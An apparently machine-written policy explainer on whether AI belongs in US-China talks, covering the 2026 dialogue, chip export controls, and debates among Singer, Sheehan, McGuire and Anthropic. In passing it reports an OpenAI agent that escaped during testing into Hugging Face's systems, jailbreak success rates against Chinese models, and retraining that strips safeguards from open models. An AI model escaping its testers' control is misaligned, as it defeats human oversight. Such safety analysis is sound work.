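# Whether AI belongs in US-China talks, and on what terms

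## What the question is and where the talks stand

The United States and China, the two leading powers in artificial intelligence (AI), first held official talks on the technology in 2024 and resumed them after a two-year gap. As of December 2026, they have a formal dialogue and have agreed to open an incident channel for alerting each other to serious AI incidents. The disputed terms are which subjects officials may raise, whether AI should be discussed together with tariffs and other trade issues, and whether either side may ask for something in return for cooperating on safety.

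The main dates are these:

- November 2023, Woodside, California: Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agree to open government talks on AI.
- May 2024, Geneva: delegations from the two governments hold the first AI dialogue.
- November 2024, Lima: Biden and Xi agree that humans, not AI, should decide on the use of nuclear weapons.
- April 2026: the American company Anthropic announces Claude Mythos, a model with an unusual ability to find security flaws in software.
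- May 2026, Beijing: President Donald Trump and Xi agree to start a new AI dialogue.
- September 2026, Washington: the two governments announce the dialogue by name and agree on the incident channel.
- November 2026, Shenzhen: Trump and Xi agree, by the American account, that humans should always take part in military decisions that use AI.

Accounts differ on when the talks began, because the leaders' agreement came half a year before the delegations met. The Decoder's *The US and China are considering formal talks on AI* dates their start to 2023. The newsletter *China-US launch AI dialogue. Chinese experts are cautiously optimistic* says the last dialogue before the freeze was in May 2024 and that there was no formal discussion of AI risks between then and the Beijing summit. Analysts in both countries cited Claude Mythos around the time of that summit. Singer (2026), in *Trump and Xi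 Should Tackle a Previously Impossible AI Conversation*, wrote that Mythos and a rival American model had already uncovered vulnerabilities that experts had missed for decades, and that Chinese models would probably soon match them. A Beijing think tank, the China Institutes of Contemporary International Relations, also cited Mythos in an essay on the need to manage AI's risks.

The present arrangements date from Xi's state visit to Washington. Both governments' announcements appear in *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026). The White House announced a "U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue", using the Trump administration's official term for AI, and promised the next exchange "by November 2026". China's State Council announced a "China-U.S. AI Dialogue" and put the next exchange "in November 2026". The texts are otherwise nearly the same, and both describe a dialogue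 for exchanging views on risks and benefits and a channel for incidents. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, noted that it was unclear which incidents would justify using the channel or what each side would tell the other.

Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, who leads the American side in the talks, said in a speech on 10 November that he expected the two countries to share methods for testing advanced models, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). At the Shenzhen summit on 19 November, Trump warned that regulation could hamper innovation, while Xi called for AI to remain under human control (Euronews, *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation*, 2026). The understanding on military AI became public the next day, when Bessent described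 it in a television interview. Neither side had explained how it would work, according to Udinmwen's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (2026).

### Models, chips and the American lead

Frontier models are the most capable AI models at a given time. Companies train and run them with compute, the computing power that comes mostly from specialised chips. The United States limits China's supply of those chips through export controls, which are government rules that ban the sale of goods or technology abroad or require a licence for it. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) reports that in late November the most advanced chip China could buy under licence was still the H200, a second-tier chip from the American company Nvidia. In the week of the Shenzhen summit, the Commerce Department moved to tighten the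 limits again. Its new measures also cover chips in overseas data centres, where Chinese customers can rent computing power without importing anything.

Export controls are the main tool of technology denial, the policy of keeping a rival from the chips, models or know-how it needs to catch up. Chips are the easiest of the three to stop at a border. Models are harder, above all open-weight models, because anyone can download, run and modify their trained parameters (the numbers that determine a model's behaviour), and the developer cannot recall them after release. Before the Beijing summit, officials planned to discuss attacks by non-state actors using open-source tools, The Decoder reported.

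Distillation means training one model on the outputs of another, usually stronger, model so that it gains some of that model's abilities. American critics accuse Chinese developers of distilling American models without permission.

Chris McGuire, in *How Trump Should Approach AI Talks With China*, estimated in May 2026 that the United States led China in AI by eight months. McGuire is a senior fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations, a US think tank, and led policy on AI and China in Biden's National Security Council. He also estimated that China would produce only about 2 percent as much AI computing power as US firms in 2026. Chinese developers use much more computing power than China produces, which helps explain why the US lead is not longer. According to McGuire, they buy American chips, use others remotely through cloud services, smuggle some in through third countries, and manufacture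 their own with American chipmaking technology. He thinks closing these routes could extend the lead to eighteen or twenty-four months.

These are one analyst's estimates, and he is arguing for tighter controls. Administration officials have been vaguer. Bessent called the Chinese "substantially behind us" during the Beijing summit, in an interview covered by The Sun Daily's *US and China discuss AI guardrails in Beijing talks* (2026). In November he said they were "probably many years behind", but he was talking about chips. China can be years behind in chipmaking and only months behind in models as long as its companies can get American hardware.

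People draw opposite conclusions about the talks from the size of the lead. Singer, a China specialist at another American think tank, the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, thinks a short lag means that Chinese models will soon pose the same dangers as American ones, so the two governments share a problem and should discuss it without delay. McGuire thinks this means that Chinese leaders still believe they can catch up, and will not accept limits as long as they believe it.

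It is also unclear how badly China wants the chips it can legally buy. McGuire writes that Chinese companies and leaders have repeatedly named export controls as the biggest constraint on the country's AI development. Yet in November Bessent described a "paucity of orders" for the H200, which he attributed to China's effort to build its own supply. Chip controls also hardly came up at the Beijing summit. MLex's *Xi, Trump sidestep chip curbs while reviving AI security talks* (2026) attributes this partly to reduced urgency in Beijing as China pushes for self-sufficiency. Both accounts may be right, since a government can resent the controls as a whole and still not care much for the second-best chip. That distinction matters a lot to anyone who hopes to trade chips for Chinese cooperation.

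### Four questions in one

Whether AI should be "included" in US-China talks or "kept separate" sounds like a single question. It is at least four, and people who appear to disagree are sometimes answering different ones:

1. Should the two governments discuss AI at all?
2. Should AI have its own forum, or should officials handle it in the trade consultation channel, the standing economic and trade talks that Bessent and Vice Premier He Lifeng lead?
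3. May either government exchange a concession on AI for a concession on something else?
4. Should the AI agenda cover only safety, or also chips, distillation and access to models?

China had long sought a dialogue on AI safety, as McGuire notes, and the Trump administration agreed to one in May 2026. Both governments at first criticised the idea of deliberately restricting AI development. Later in the year, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for stricter regulation of frontier AI and argued that it would require cooperation between the two countries. Trump dismissed fears of an existential threat from AI as a "sick conspiracy" to hand China the advantage, while Chinese officials and state-backed media accused Amodei of fearmongering to deny China the advantage. The two governments still announced the dialogue in September.

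It is less clear whether the AI dialogue is a separate track in the strict sense, meaning a forum for one subject that is insulated from disputes over others. It has its own name, which suggests a separate track, but it began inside the trade talks. On 24 September a spokesperson for China's commerce ministry said that the two sides had held their first AI dialogue "under the China-US economic and trade consultation mechanism", during the eighth round of trade consultations, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). The announcements two days later both refer to the "next" exchange, so officials seem to have counted the session in the trade round as the first.

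The trade and AI talks also share officials. Bessent runs the trade talks and took charge of the AI talks, and in the preparations for Beijing his Chinese counterpart on AI was a vice finance minister, Liao Min. ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026) describes September summit statements that cover the AI channel along with tariff cuts on roughly $30 billion of goods. The American statement also includes coal purchases and shipments of rare earths. Trump and Xi are due to meet again in Miami in mid-December, where they will probably discuss the future of their tariff truce. Because the same few officials answer for both AI and trade, keeping the two separate depends on their restraint, though none of this proves that anyone has traded AI against tariffs.

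Talks in the same venue can differ in whether the two sides trade concessions. In a dialogue, they exchange information and views, and neither side's conduct depends on a concession by the other. In a negotiation, each side offers something on condition that the other does too. Linkage makes progress or concessions on one issue depend on another issue. The most debated linkage is a chips-for-safety deal, in which the United States would ease its chip controls and China would accept commitments on AI safety. Singer thinks Washington should reject such a deal in 2026, as it did in 2024.

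A separate forum does not prevent linkage. Either government could suspend a stand-alone AI dialogue over tariffs, and a trade delegation could compare safety tests with no conditions attached. Bessent has presented the Shenzhen understanding as free of linkage. He said the agreement on human involvement in military operations had "nothing to do with competition", AsiaOne reported, in the same interview in which he defended chip restrictions and called for American companies to keep their lead.

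American and Chinese officials have described the agenda differently. In May, Bessent described the coming talks as an effort to stop powerful models from spreading to non-state actors. China's ambassador in Washington, Xie Feng, spoke more broadly of a "race to the top" on safety. Cai Cuihong of Fudan University in Shanghai favoured a list limited to high-risk issues, including cyberattacks, loss of control over autonomous systems, and AI in nuclear command. She also cautioned, in comments collected in *China-US launch AI dialogue. Chinese experts are cautiously optimistic*, that security should not become an excuse for restricting civilian AI and open-source models. Even an agenda limited to safety therefore leaves room for argument about what counts as safety. Putting a subject on the agenda also doesn't mean that either side will bargain over it. American officials could complain about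 distillation, or Chinese officials about export controls, without either side offering a concession.

McGuire's position shows why it helps to keep the four questions separate. He supports discussing AI because he thinks the subject is too important to ignore. He wants the dialogue to deal exclusively with safety, and he wants American officials to make clear from the start that it will not cover export controls. He opposes loosening those controls in return for Chinese cooperation and wants Washington to tighten them as far as it can while the talks go on. Someone who knew only that he wants chips kept out of the talks might think he favors quiet technical cooperation, while someone who knew only his phrase "maximum pressure" might think he opposes talking. He and Singer give much the same answers to the four questions but disagree about what the United States should do outside the talks.

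They also disagree about what a safety dialogue is for. In the long term, McGuire wants an agreement that would place some limits on China's AI development and modest limits on American capabilities. Singer's first aim is to compare methods of testing models for extreme risks. Brookings' *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks*, a commentary whose authors had urged the two governments to restart talks on reducing AI risks, criticizes McGuire's aim.

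### The main positions

Singer and the Bloomberg columnist Catherine Thorbecke (2026), in *The Art of (Not) Making an AI Safety Deal With China*, are among those who want talks about the dangers both countries share, kept separate from the economic contest. McGuire and others would tighten export controls first, and expect little from a narrow dialogue until China has fallen further behind. Domino Theory's *How Chip Export Controls Might Factor Into the U.S.-China AI Safety Dialogue* reports that other experts think a safety dialogue requires looser controls, a view that leads towards a single bargain covering chips and safety. Chinese commentators want reciprocal talks that are not used to contain China's rise, and Cai wants developing countries to help make the rules.

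## The case for separate talks limited to shared safety risks

Most people who want to keep AI safety separate from trade expect the US-China rivalry to continue, and have designed their proposals to work despite it. Matt Sheehan, who like Singer studies Chinese technology at the Carnegie Endowment, calls this approach "AI safety in parallel" in *A Path Forward on AI Safety for the United States and China* (2026). He thinks each country should keep building advanced AI while taking precautions for its own security, whatever the other does. Officials would meet to compare emerging threats and ways of detecting dangerous abilities in models. Neither side would owe the other anything for taking part, and binding agreements would be a bonus.

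Singer has made a similar case twice, first in *America and China Can Make AI Safer* (Knight and Singer, 2026), published in the magazine Foreign Affairs in April, and then alone in the shorter Carnegie piece in May. Mark MacCarthy, who teaches technology policy at Georgetown University, and Carl Schonander, a former US diplomat who has also worked for the Chinese company Tencent, wrote the July Brookings commentary. They borrow Sheehan's word "parallel" and rule out any step that one side takes only because the other has agreed to match it.

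The argument rests on four claims: that some AI risks threaten both countries, that each government would reduce them for its own reasons, that disputes over chips and trade crowd out technical discussion, and that officials can share ways of testing models without giving away an advantage.

### What officials would discuss

The proposals overlap most on testing, especially on red teams, which try to make a model misbehave to find its weaknesses.

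| Proposal | On the agenda | Off the agenda |
|---|---|---|
| Sheehan | Emerging threats; tests for abilities such as designing pathogens or evading human control; how each country regulates AI | Bargaining over chips; techniques that add more to a model's capability than to its safety |
| Knight and Singer | How to organise red teams and laboratory studies; filters and usage limits that work from outside a model | Specific red-team tactics; hazardous biological or chemical knowledge; safeguards that require access to a model's inner workings |
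| Singer | How to test models for extreme risks | A chips-for-safety deal; a general easing of AI competition; prompts that extract sensitive data |
| Brookings | Cyberattacks; biological, chemical and nuclear weapons; failures that could damage critical infrastructure; security of open models | Export controls; pressure on China's open-source policy; Chinese access to US models |

Sheehan's agenda is the only one that gives much space to what Americans could learn from China. He argues that China has for several years required developers to register and test models without dramatically slowing innovation, and that US officials could study that system without copying the censorship it also serves.

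The Brookings proposal excludes export controls from safety talks. MacCarthy and Schonander do not want China to use the talks to loosen the controls, or the United States to use the talks to hold back Chinese models. Paul Triolo, an industry analyst, had suggested that the dialogue might define "red lines", or agreed limits on conduct, for cyber operations, biosecurity and model theft. MacCarthy and Schonander reply that it is too early for such limits, which are more than anyone can reasonably hope for in the next phase.

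Leaving access to American models out of the talks sacrifices some safety. Anthropic gave Mythos to a group of organisations, which has since grown to 150 in 15 countries, so that they could find and repair flaws in their own systems. The group includes no Chinese institution, and Anthropic's chief executive refused a Chinese think tank's request for access. MacCarthy and Schonander concede that access might help Chinese institutions defend themselves, but they accept Triolo's judgement that the idea is "politically radioactive" in Washington. Their agenda therefore depends on what is politically acceptable in the United States as well as on which risks the two countries share.

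### Which risks both countries share

Someone can use AI to design a pathogen or attack a power grid from anywhere, with a model from either country. Knight and Singer are most worried about Chinese models. They cite US government research on R1-0528, an older model from the Chinese company DeepSeek. Standard jailbreaks (methods of getting past a model's safety controls) drew harmful responses from DeepSeek's models 94 percent of the time, compared with 8 percent for comparable American systems. *Trump-Xi Summit in Beijing Should Make Shared AI Risks a Priority* (MacCarthy and Schonander, 2026) cites an evaluation in which a newer Chinese model, Kimi K2.5, refused requests for help with bioweapons less reliably than American models did.

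Chinese researchers have found similar dangers. In July 2025 the state-backed Shanghai AI Lab tested 18 language models in seven areas of risk and found biological and chemical risks in most of them. American systems can also cause trouble across borders. *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust* (Xiao 2026) describes how an OpenAI agent reportedly escaped during testing into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing models. An open model from the Chinese company Z.ai helped contain it.

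The two countries share some AI risks, but fewer than the agendas suggest, because governments want some of the dangerous abilities for themselves. Perry World House's *U.S.-China AI Cooperation Under Trump 2.0* gives the examples of finding unknown software flaws to attack, persuading people to become spies, and disrupting an enemy's AI systems, and judges that neither country is likely to give these up. Before the September talks, the United States wanted to discuss cooperation on monitoring AI-directed cyberattacks, according to Deccan Chronicle's *US, China Gear Up For Mid-September AI Safety Talks* (2026). The two governments could cooperate on monitoring attacks by criminals while hiding their best methods from each other. Loss of control is more clearly a shared risk, because neither government gains from a system that escapes its operators.

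The two sides also use the word "safety" differently. According to the newsletter AI Safety in China, a Chinese government-affiliated institute compared Chinese and foreign safety tests and found that they used similar methods. But the foreign tests concentrated on frontier risks and malicious intentions, while the Chinese ones looked more at whether models complied with domestic law and values. An American delegation could therefore agree with a Chinese paper on test methods but have no interest in what the tests measure.

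In *How Trump and Xi Can Do AI Safety*, former US diplomat Jay Kimmel tried to find out which topics the two countries might cooperate on despite these differences. Kimmel asked seven former American officials and six people involved in unofficial AI safety talks to rate twelve topics for value and feasibility. Both groups thought cooperation was valuable. The former officials, who had attended earlier dialogues with China, thought progress was more likely than not on only two topics, nuclear risk and the use of new models to fix vulnerabilities in open-source software. When Kimmel combined the feasibility and value ratings, the leading topics included chemical and biological threats and risks from non-state actors.

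The views of thirteen people, mostly one diplomat's contacts, are limited evidence. But the officials' choice of open-source software offers a partial way around the problem of access. A repair to widely used open-source code protects both Chinese and American users, and neither country has to hand over the model that found the flaw.

### What each would do for its own reasons

Sheehan expects the two countries to make the most important safety decisions domestically, with diplomacy in a supporting role. The Brookings commentary illustrates this with the 2024 statement by Biden and Xi on human control of nuclear weapons. The two governments negotiated when and how to announce the policy, but neither made its restraint depend on the other's, because each thought the policy was sensible anyway.

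Some evidence suggests that both governments would act on AI risks without being offered anything in return. China's safety framework of September 2025 warns that AI could make it easier to develop weapons of mass destruction and could replicate itself beyond human control. According to AI Safety in China, the chair of a Chinese standards group has called for anticipating frontier risks and exploring ways for countries to recognise each other's test results. In June 2026 the Trump administration set up a voluntary system for evaluating high-risk models before release. Practice is less consistent, with only five of ten leading Chinese developers having reported safety evaluations alongside any release over the past year, according to a September column by Thorbecke in Jewish World Review.

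Self-interest explains minor precautions better than ones that could put a country behind its rival. A developer loses little by checking whether its model helps people make a pathogen. But a government might accept a six-month delay to a powerful model only if its rival did the same. Under parallel action, neither government can set that kind of condition, so this approach is of little use for the safety measures that would set a country back most in the race.

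Sheehan's partial answer is that leaders who know nothing about the other side's precautions will assume it takes none, and that regular contact can correct this. This works if the other side does take precautions, but if American officials learned that a leading Chinese laboratory barely tests its models, or Chinese officials learned the same about an American one, the talks might strengthen the case for racing.

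### Keeping chips out of the room

The evidence that contested issues crowd out technical work comes largely from one meeting, held in Geneva in 2024, where American technical experts faced Chinese diplomats who were more concerned with chip controls. MacCarthy and Schonander put much of the blame for the meeting's problems on the mismatch between the delegations, which a narrower agenda would not have fixed. They want each side to send senior officials and technical experts together.

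Chinese officials also have strong reasons to raise chips whatever the meeting is called. Export controls and entity listings, which restrict sales to named companies, are now China's main grievance, ahead of tariffs, according to Asia Society's *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026*. Kimmel wants to leave export controls to the economic channels that already handle them. This makes sense, but a separate AI dialogue would then partly depend on the trade talks, because Chinese officials can more easily leave chips out of one meeting if they can raise them in another.

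A narrow agenda also does not protect talks from a crisis elsewhere. After Nancy Pelosi, then Speaker of the House of Representatives, visited Taiwan in 2022, China suspended military, law enforcement and climate talks, even though climate officials had kept to their subject. Xiao, one of several Chinese scholars who favour narrow talks, warns against new sanctions or technology restrictions immediately before a session.

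Godek and Elmgren are more hopeful in *Establishing a U.S.-China AI Risk and Incident Dialogue*. Citing precedents such as the two countries' consultations on military safety at sea, they argue that dialogues can last when meetings are regular, the scope is narrow and both sides see some value in attending. On their account, a narrow scope helps only if the other two conditions are also met. A narrow scope may also make a suspended dialogue easier to restart, since officials have fewer disputes to settle first.

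### Sharing how to test, but not what works

Many critics fear that officials would teach a rival to build the abilities they are trying to detect. Singer co-wrote a 2025 paper on this problem, *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues). It compares four kinds of cooperation: methods for verifying claims about AI systems, shared protocols, common infrastructure, and evaluations of models. For each, it considers whether joint work might advance dangerous capabilities in general, help the rival in particular, expose sensitive information or create openings for sabotage.

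Verification and protocols came out as easier areas than evaluations, which are at the centre of the Carnegie and Brookings proposals. The main problem with evaluations is elicitation, which means getting a model to perform at its best. Evaluators need it to find out how dangerous a model could be, but developers can use the same techniques to make the model more useful. Bucknall and colleagues give the example of telling a model to "think step by step", which began as a simple instruction and greatly improved performance on many tasks. A good numerical test for a dangerous ability can also guide someone trying to create that ability.

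Knight and Singer answer that governments should discuss how they look for risks but not disclose what they find. Their most detailed example is laboratory studies in which people with different levels of expertise try to carry out a biological task with help from an AI model. Researchers then measure whether they do it faster or more accurately than they could with published literature alone. The two countries could compare the laboratory's security rules and the harmless experiments that stand in for dangerous ones, but they would not reveal how their experts got the model to help. For red teams, they could discuss how to set up experiments, when to use other models in place of human testers, and how to probe models that browse the internet or write code by themselves.

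Sheehan would rather weigh safety gains against capability gains than follow a fixed rule. He would probably want even an adversary to adopt a technique that made its models 25 percent safer and 2 percent more capable. If officials found a technical exchange too risky, they could move to a more general discussion of their approach. The percentages are only illustrative, because nobody can measure a technique's effects that precisely before sharing it. The people best able to estimate them work for frontier developers, so Singer wants the US government to consult those companies about what to withhold, while bearing in mind that they have their own interests.

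These limits would probably prevent the worst leaks, but they would also remove some of the most useful material. A red team that knows how to organise itself but not which attacks succeed still has a lot to discover. Other joint work would lose less under the limits. Bucknall and colleagues suggest that rivals could study why test results are unreliable, for instance because a model has already seen the questions in training, or could agree on what counts as an AI incident. The United States helped its Cold War rival in this way in the early 1960s, when it shared with the Soviet Union basic designs for devices that prevent unauthorised nuclear detonations. Those early devices were simple enough to explain without revealing much about the weapons. It is unclear whether any important AI safeguard is equally simple.

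### A hard case: safeguards on open-weight models

Safety is hardest to separate from competition with open-weight models. Users can retrain such a model to remove the refusals its developer built in. Kristy Loke and Stephen Casper note in The Wire China's *The AI Issue America and China Can Cooperate On Now* (2026) that open models have consistently been a few months behind the best closed ones. If that continues, anyone will eventually be able to download a model with abilities like those of Mythos, which creates a safety problem for Washington.

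Beijing's commercial strategy is to promote open models, which spread Chinese technology through foreign products and soften the effect of American chip controls. According to Loke and Casper, 41 percent of models downloaded from Hugging Face come from Chinese companies. In July 2026 the Chinese company Moonshot AI released Kimi K3, an open model that overtook Anthropic's Fable 5 on a prominent coding leaderboard within a day. The next day Xi urged an audience in Shanghai to seize a "rare, historic opportunity" to encourage open source, as The Wire China's *Can China Keep Its AI Open* (2026) reports.

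Suppose American officials brought to the dialogue a test showing that a Chinese open model, after a little retraining, would help a novice make a pathogen. Chinese officials could agree to joint research on safeguards that survive retraining, as the Brookings commentary recommends. This would place almost no burden on their companies. They could also ask developers to test for the problem before release, which would delay releases somewhat. Or they could stop the company from releasing the weights, which would work immediately but would mean giving up the open-model strategy in that case.

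MacCarthy and Schonander would stop well before that last step. They expect China to see any pressure to restrict open models as a backdoor attempt to hold back its industry. The United States would also be asking China to accept a limit it does not impose on itself, since the Trump administration's 2025 AI Action Plan promotes open models. American companies also have a stake in open models. CEPA's *America's AI Advantage Depends on Competition and Compute* reports that technology companies rejected a ban on open weights in a letter, and that OpenAI signed it days later.

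Drawing the line here is reasonable as long as technical safeguards have some chance of working. MacCarthy and Schonander themselves call the security of open models an unsolved problem. If nobody solves it before open models can do catastrophic harm, the effective precaution will be to withhold the weights, which their agenda doesn't cover.

Loke and Casper see open models as an unusually good place to start. Researchers in either country can download one and check it against a standard, so neither government has to trust the other's word. Loke and Casper propose a joint technical working group, which might later develop shared standards for high-risk open models and perhaps red lines. Their point about checking is strong, but it applies after someone has set the standard. They acknowledge that both governments may be tempted to use safety standards against each other.

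Tech Policy Press' *How the US and China Can Step Back From the Battle* proposes that the United States require platforms and cloud providers to check that foreign open models have passed American safety tests before hosting them. The tests would apply to all models, and the plan needs no bargain with China. But depending on who writes them, tests that keep dangerous models off American platforms could also keep out cheap competitors. One rough way to tell whether a test serves safety or protectionism is to ask whether Washington would demand the same of an ally's company.

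Beijing's recent restrictions are just as hard to classify. In July it discussed limits on overseas access to the best Chinese models with Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai, according to The Straits Times' *Beijing is looking at curbing overseas access to China’s top AI models* (2026). In October it published draft export controls on 23 AI technologies. *China won’t stop its AI from going global* (2026) says the draft covers moving the underlying technology abroad but not using a Chinese model through a website or app. It also says the draft offers automatic licences for open-source releases. A contributor to DigiChina's *Forum*, writing before the draft appeared, could not tell whether the talk of restrictions came from concern about safety or fear of losing know-how.

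The draft seems mostly meant to protect know-how. Global Times' *China adds 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and PV for export controls* (2026) says it aims to prevent the outflow of core technologies, and the outright bans include models trained on sensitive national data. Officials have also mentioned misuse and human control. China is evidently willing to restrict its models for its own reasons, as the parallel approach predicts, but those may not be the reasons Americans hope to discuss. The rules would also do little about the pathogen in the example, because open releases would get a licence automatically.

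### What talk without commitments can change

Sheehan argues that the talks can build confidence without trust, in reply to the objection that even a well-run exchange might not change what either country does. American officials could not take Beijing's word that it treats a risk "very seriously". But over several meetings they could usually tell whether their Chinese counterparts had thought hard about the risk and worked on safeguards, which would help them predict what China might do. According to Chow (2026), in *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests*, former US officials made a related argument in July that safety talks give Washington valuable insight into China's advances, risks and vulnerabilities. That argument may persuade sceptics in Congress, but it could also make Chinese officials less willing to speak openly.

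Knight and Singer describe how China tightened its gene-editing rules without a bargain. In 2018 the Chinese scientist He Jiankui announced that he had edited the genes of newborn twins. After an international outcry and encouragement from foreign bodies, China punished him, outlawed unauthorised editing of human genes that pass to children, and set up a national ethics committee. The precedent is encouraging but only loosely comparable to AI, because China was responding to a public scandal and its biotechnology companies had little to lose. Knight and Singer also say only that many of the rules now match Western ones "on paper".

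Formal commitments do not always change much either. In 2015 the two governments promised not to steal trade secrets through cyberattacks for commercial advantage. Kimmel calls that agreement short-lived and unenforceable, because it depended on judging the other side's intent and neither trusted the other to do so. If the two sides exchange test methods, each can at least keep using them if the other loses interest. Sheehan admits that this might well be insufficient, depending on how the technology develops, and says the two countries would then have to adapt quickly, though he does not say how.

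## The case for pressure first and narrow talks second

Parallel precautions may prove too weak, as Sheehan admits, and the two countries would then need a binding agreement. McGuire thinks they will need one eventually, but he expects China to refuse until the United States has pulled much further ahead. He would use export controls to widen the lead and, in the meantime, limit official talks to safety.

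McGuire thinks Chinese leaders worry more about falling further behind the United States than about terrorists or criminals using a dangerous model, so they treat safety talks as a way to get technology. His main evidence is the Geneva meeting of 2024, where Chinese diplomats complained about chip controls. He also points to China's long refusal to accept substantive arms control with the United States. Leading Chinese military strategists have called arms control a "struggle" in which great powers protect their advantages, and have argued that Soviet concessions contributed to the Soviet Union's decline. China has also never been through anything like the Cuban Missile Crisis of 1962. On McGuire's account, nuclear talks between Washington and Moscow had achieved nothing substantive before the crisis. Nine months after it, the two governments agreed on a hotline and a partial ban on nuclear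 tests.

From this he concludes that China will reject meaningful limits as long as it thinks it can catch up and does not fear punishment for cheating. Washington could try to change that in one of three ways:

- **Concede:** loosen the controls, let China catch up, and hope that it keeps its promises.
- **Press:** tighten the controls until China sees a wide and growing gap.
- **Wait:** leave policy as it is until an AI disaster changes minds in Beijing.

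McGuire rejects conceding because American security would then depend on China's goodwill, both to keep the agreement and not to use its new abilities against the United States. He rejects waiting because it would work only after a terrible disaster, so he favors pressure. Because China makes so little AI computing power, he thinks closing the loopholes in the controls could extend an eight-month lead to eighteen or twenty-four months. Chinese leaders would then see American models as a profound danger and would accept limits on Chinese models in return for even modest limits on American ones. They would comply because the United States could use its better models to catch them cheating and retaliate.

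China could not win relief from the controls by cooperating, so the controls are not a bargaining chip in the usual sense. An agreement would instead give China some restraint on American AI. The plan therefore depends on the United States being willing to restrain itself when it is far ahead.

The Carnegie Endowment (2026) argues for a more cooperative policy but gives much the same account of Geneva, so there is little dispute about what happened there. But it was only one meeting, and diplomats who want the controls lifted may also care about safety. China also included catastrophic risks in its own safety framework without being threatened.

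### Anthropic's version

Anthropic's paper *2028* (2026) makes a related argument and compares two possible futures. In one, Washington has tightened the controls and curbed distillation, American models are 12 to 24 months ahead, and China has to wait until 2029 or 2030 for abilities that American companies reach in 2028. In the other, Chinese developers are only a few months behind.

Anthropic gives two reasons why a large lead would be good for safety. The first is domestic. When rivals are close, companies feel pressure to release models before testing them properly, and governments hesitate to regulate for fear of falling behind. The second is that a lead would give the United States more influence over safety in China. Anthropic explains the domestic effect in some detail but mostly asserts the diplomatic one. It also expects the lead to give Washington leverage over AI governance,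 trade and strategic competition, which goes well beyond McGuire's safety-only agenda.

Bessent made a similar point to CNBC during the Beijing summit, saying he doubted the two governments would be having the same discussions if China were so far ahead. As Domino Theory notes, he did not say how export controls contributed to the US lead. He was also talking about an exchange of best practices, which China agreed to when it was about eight months behind by McGuire's estimate. If he is right, the US has a reason to stay ahead, but his remark doesn't show that a two-year lead would produce anything more.

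Anthropic has a financial interest in the policies it recommends. They would promote American AI abroad and hold back foreign competitors, including developers of cheap open-weight models that could take some of its customers. The Decoder's *Anthropic frames AI competition with China as a now-or-never moment for Washington* points out that the paper came out on 14 May, during Trump's visit to Beijing and while Congress was debating chip controls. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) described the company as ahead of its rivals and preparing to sell shares to the public. Researchers at Fudan University have found that the proposals in another policy essay from the company's chief executive, Dario Amodei, closely overlap with Anthropic's commercial interests.

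Anthropic has also given up business for this position. Chhabra (2025), testifying to the US Senate for the company, said it had stopped serving companies majority-owned by Chinese entities anywhere in the world, and that no other frontier developer had gone so far. This does not show that the argument is right. McGuire and Anthropic are also probably not fully independent of each other, since several former Biden officials who shaped AI policy now work for the company.

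### Would tighter controls widen the lead?

The record of US chip controls so far is not encouraging. They were in place throughout the period since ChatGPT appeared in late 2022, and China still seems to have narrowed the gap in AI. In July, in the Council on Foreign Relations' *The Real AI Race Isn’t About Models. It’s About Compute*, Jordan Schneider, who founded the newsletter ChinaTalk, gave a rough estimate that China was 18 months behind at the start of that period. He said the gap then fell to nine months, rose to twelve, and was perhaps six by the time he spoke.

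Supporters reply that the controls leaked. Federal prosecutors have charged a co-founder of the American server maker Supermicro and two others with diverting $2.5 billion worth of servers to China. Anthropic also cites a Financial Times report that Alibaba and ByteDance train their best models on restricted American chips in South-East Asian data centres. On this view, nobody has yet tried the policy McGuire recommends. The Commerce Department's November measures on overseas data centres should be a better test because they target one of the largest gaps in the controls.

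There is more evidence that controls limit China's computing power than that they limit the quality of its best models. Anthropic cites an estimate that the Chinese company Huawei will produce 4 percent as much total computing power as Nvidia in 2026 and 2 percent as much in 2027. Schneider estimates that the rest of the world has access to ten to thirteen times as much AI computing power as China, and expects that ratio to last five years. Yet despite that disadvantage, Chinese developers were only about six months behind. Running a model for millions of users takes far more computing power than training it, so a shortage may hurt China's AI business more than its most advanced research.

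McGuire gives no calculation for his 18 to 24 months. Anthropic does offer a mechanism, in which developers with more chips can run more experiments and better models then help design their successors. This could turn a lead in chips into a growing lead in models. But successful methods also spread through publications, staff and the models themselves. Graylin and Rosenwasser (2026) argue in *Will the New Export Controls Shake the Foundations of the U.S. AI Industry?* that export controls cannot stop frontier AI from spreading.

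### Would China sign if it were far behind?

McGuire was an arms control expert at the State Department before he moved to AI, and in September he returned to the history of arms control in the Council on Foreign Relations' *How to Reach an AI Arms Control Deal With China*. Much of that history seems to count against him. Nearly all the agreements that limited American and Soviet strategic weapons came when the two countries were roughly equal, and kept them that way. Mahmood (2026) drew on this history in *The AI accord leaves weapons out* to object that arms control has worked only between equals, while Washington now wants a two-year lead first.

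McGuire responds by citing the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of 1987, which heavily favoured the United States. The Soviet Union destroyed 1,846 missiles and the United States 846, and the treaty did not limit the sea- and air-launched missiles in which the United States was ahead. Mikhail Gorbachev accepted these terms because he had concluded that his country could not afford to continue the arms race. McGuire concludes that a weaker power will sign such a treaty once it believes it has lost. Equality between the two powers could also lead to an agreement, but the United States could reach it only by giving up its lead.

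The INF case shows that such an agreement is possible, but it is an imperfect precedent for AI. The treaty removed one class of weapon and left the Soviet Union with a vast nuclear arsenal, so Gorbachev did not risk the country's survival by signing it. McGuire says Washington and Beijing correctly see leadership in AI as strategically existential. If so, he is asking China to concede far more than Gorbachev did. The Soviet leadership also took about four decades to reach its conclusion, while McGuire's plan has to work before models become too dangerous for further delay.

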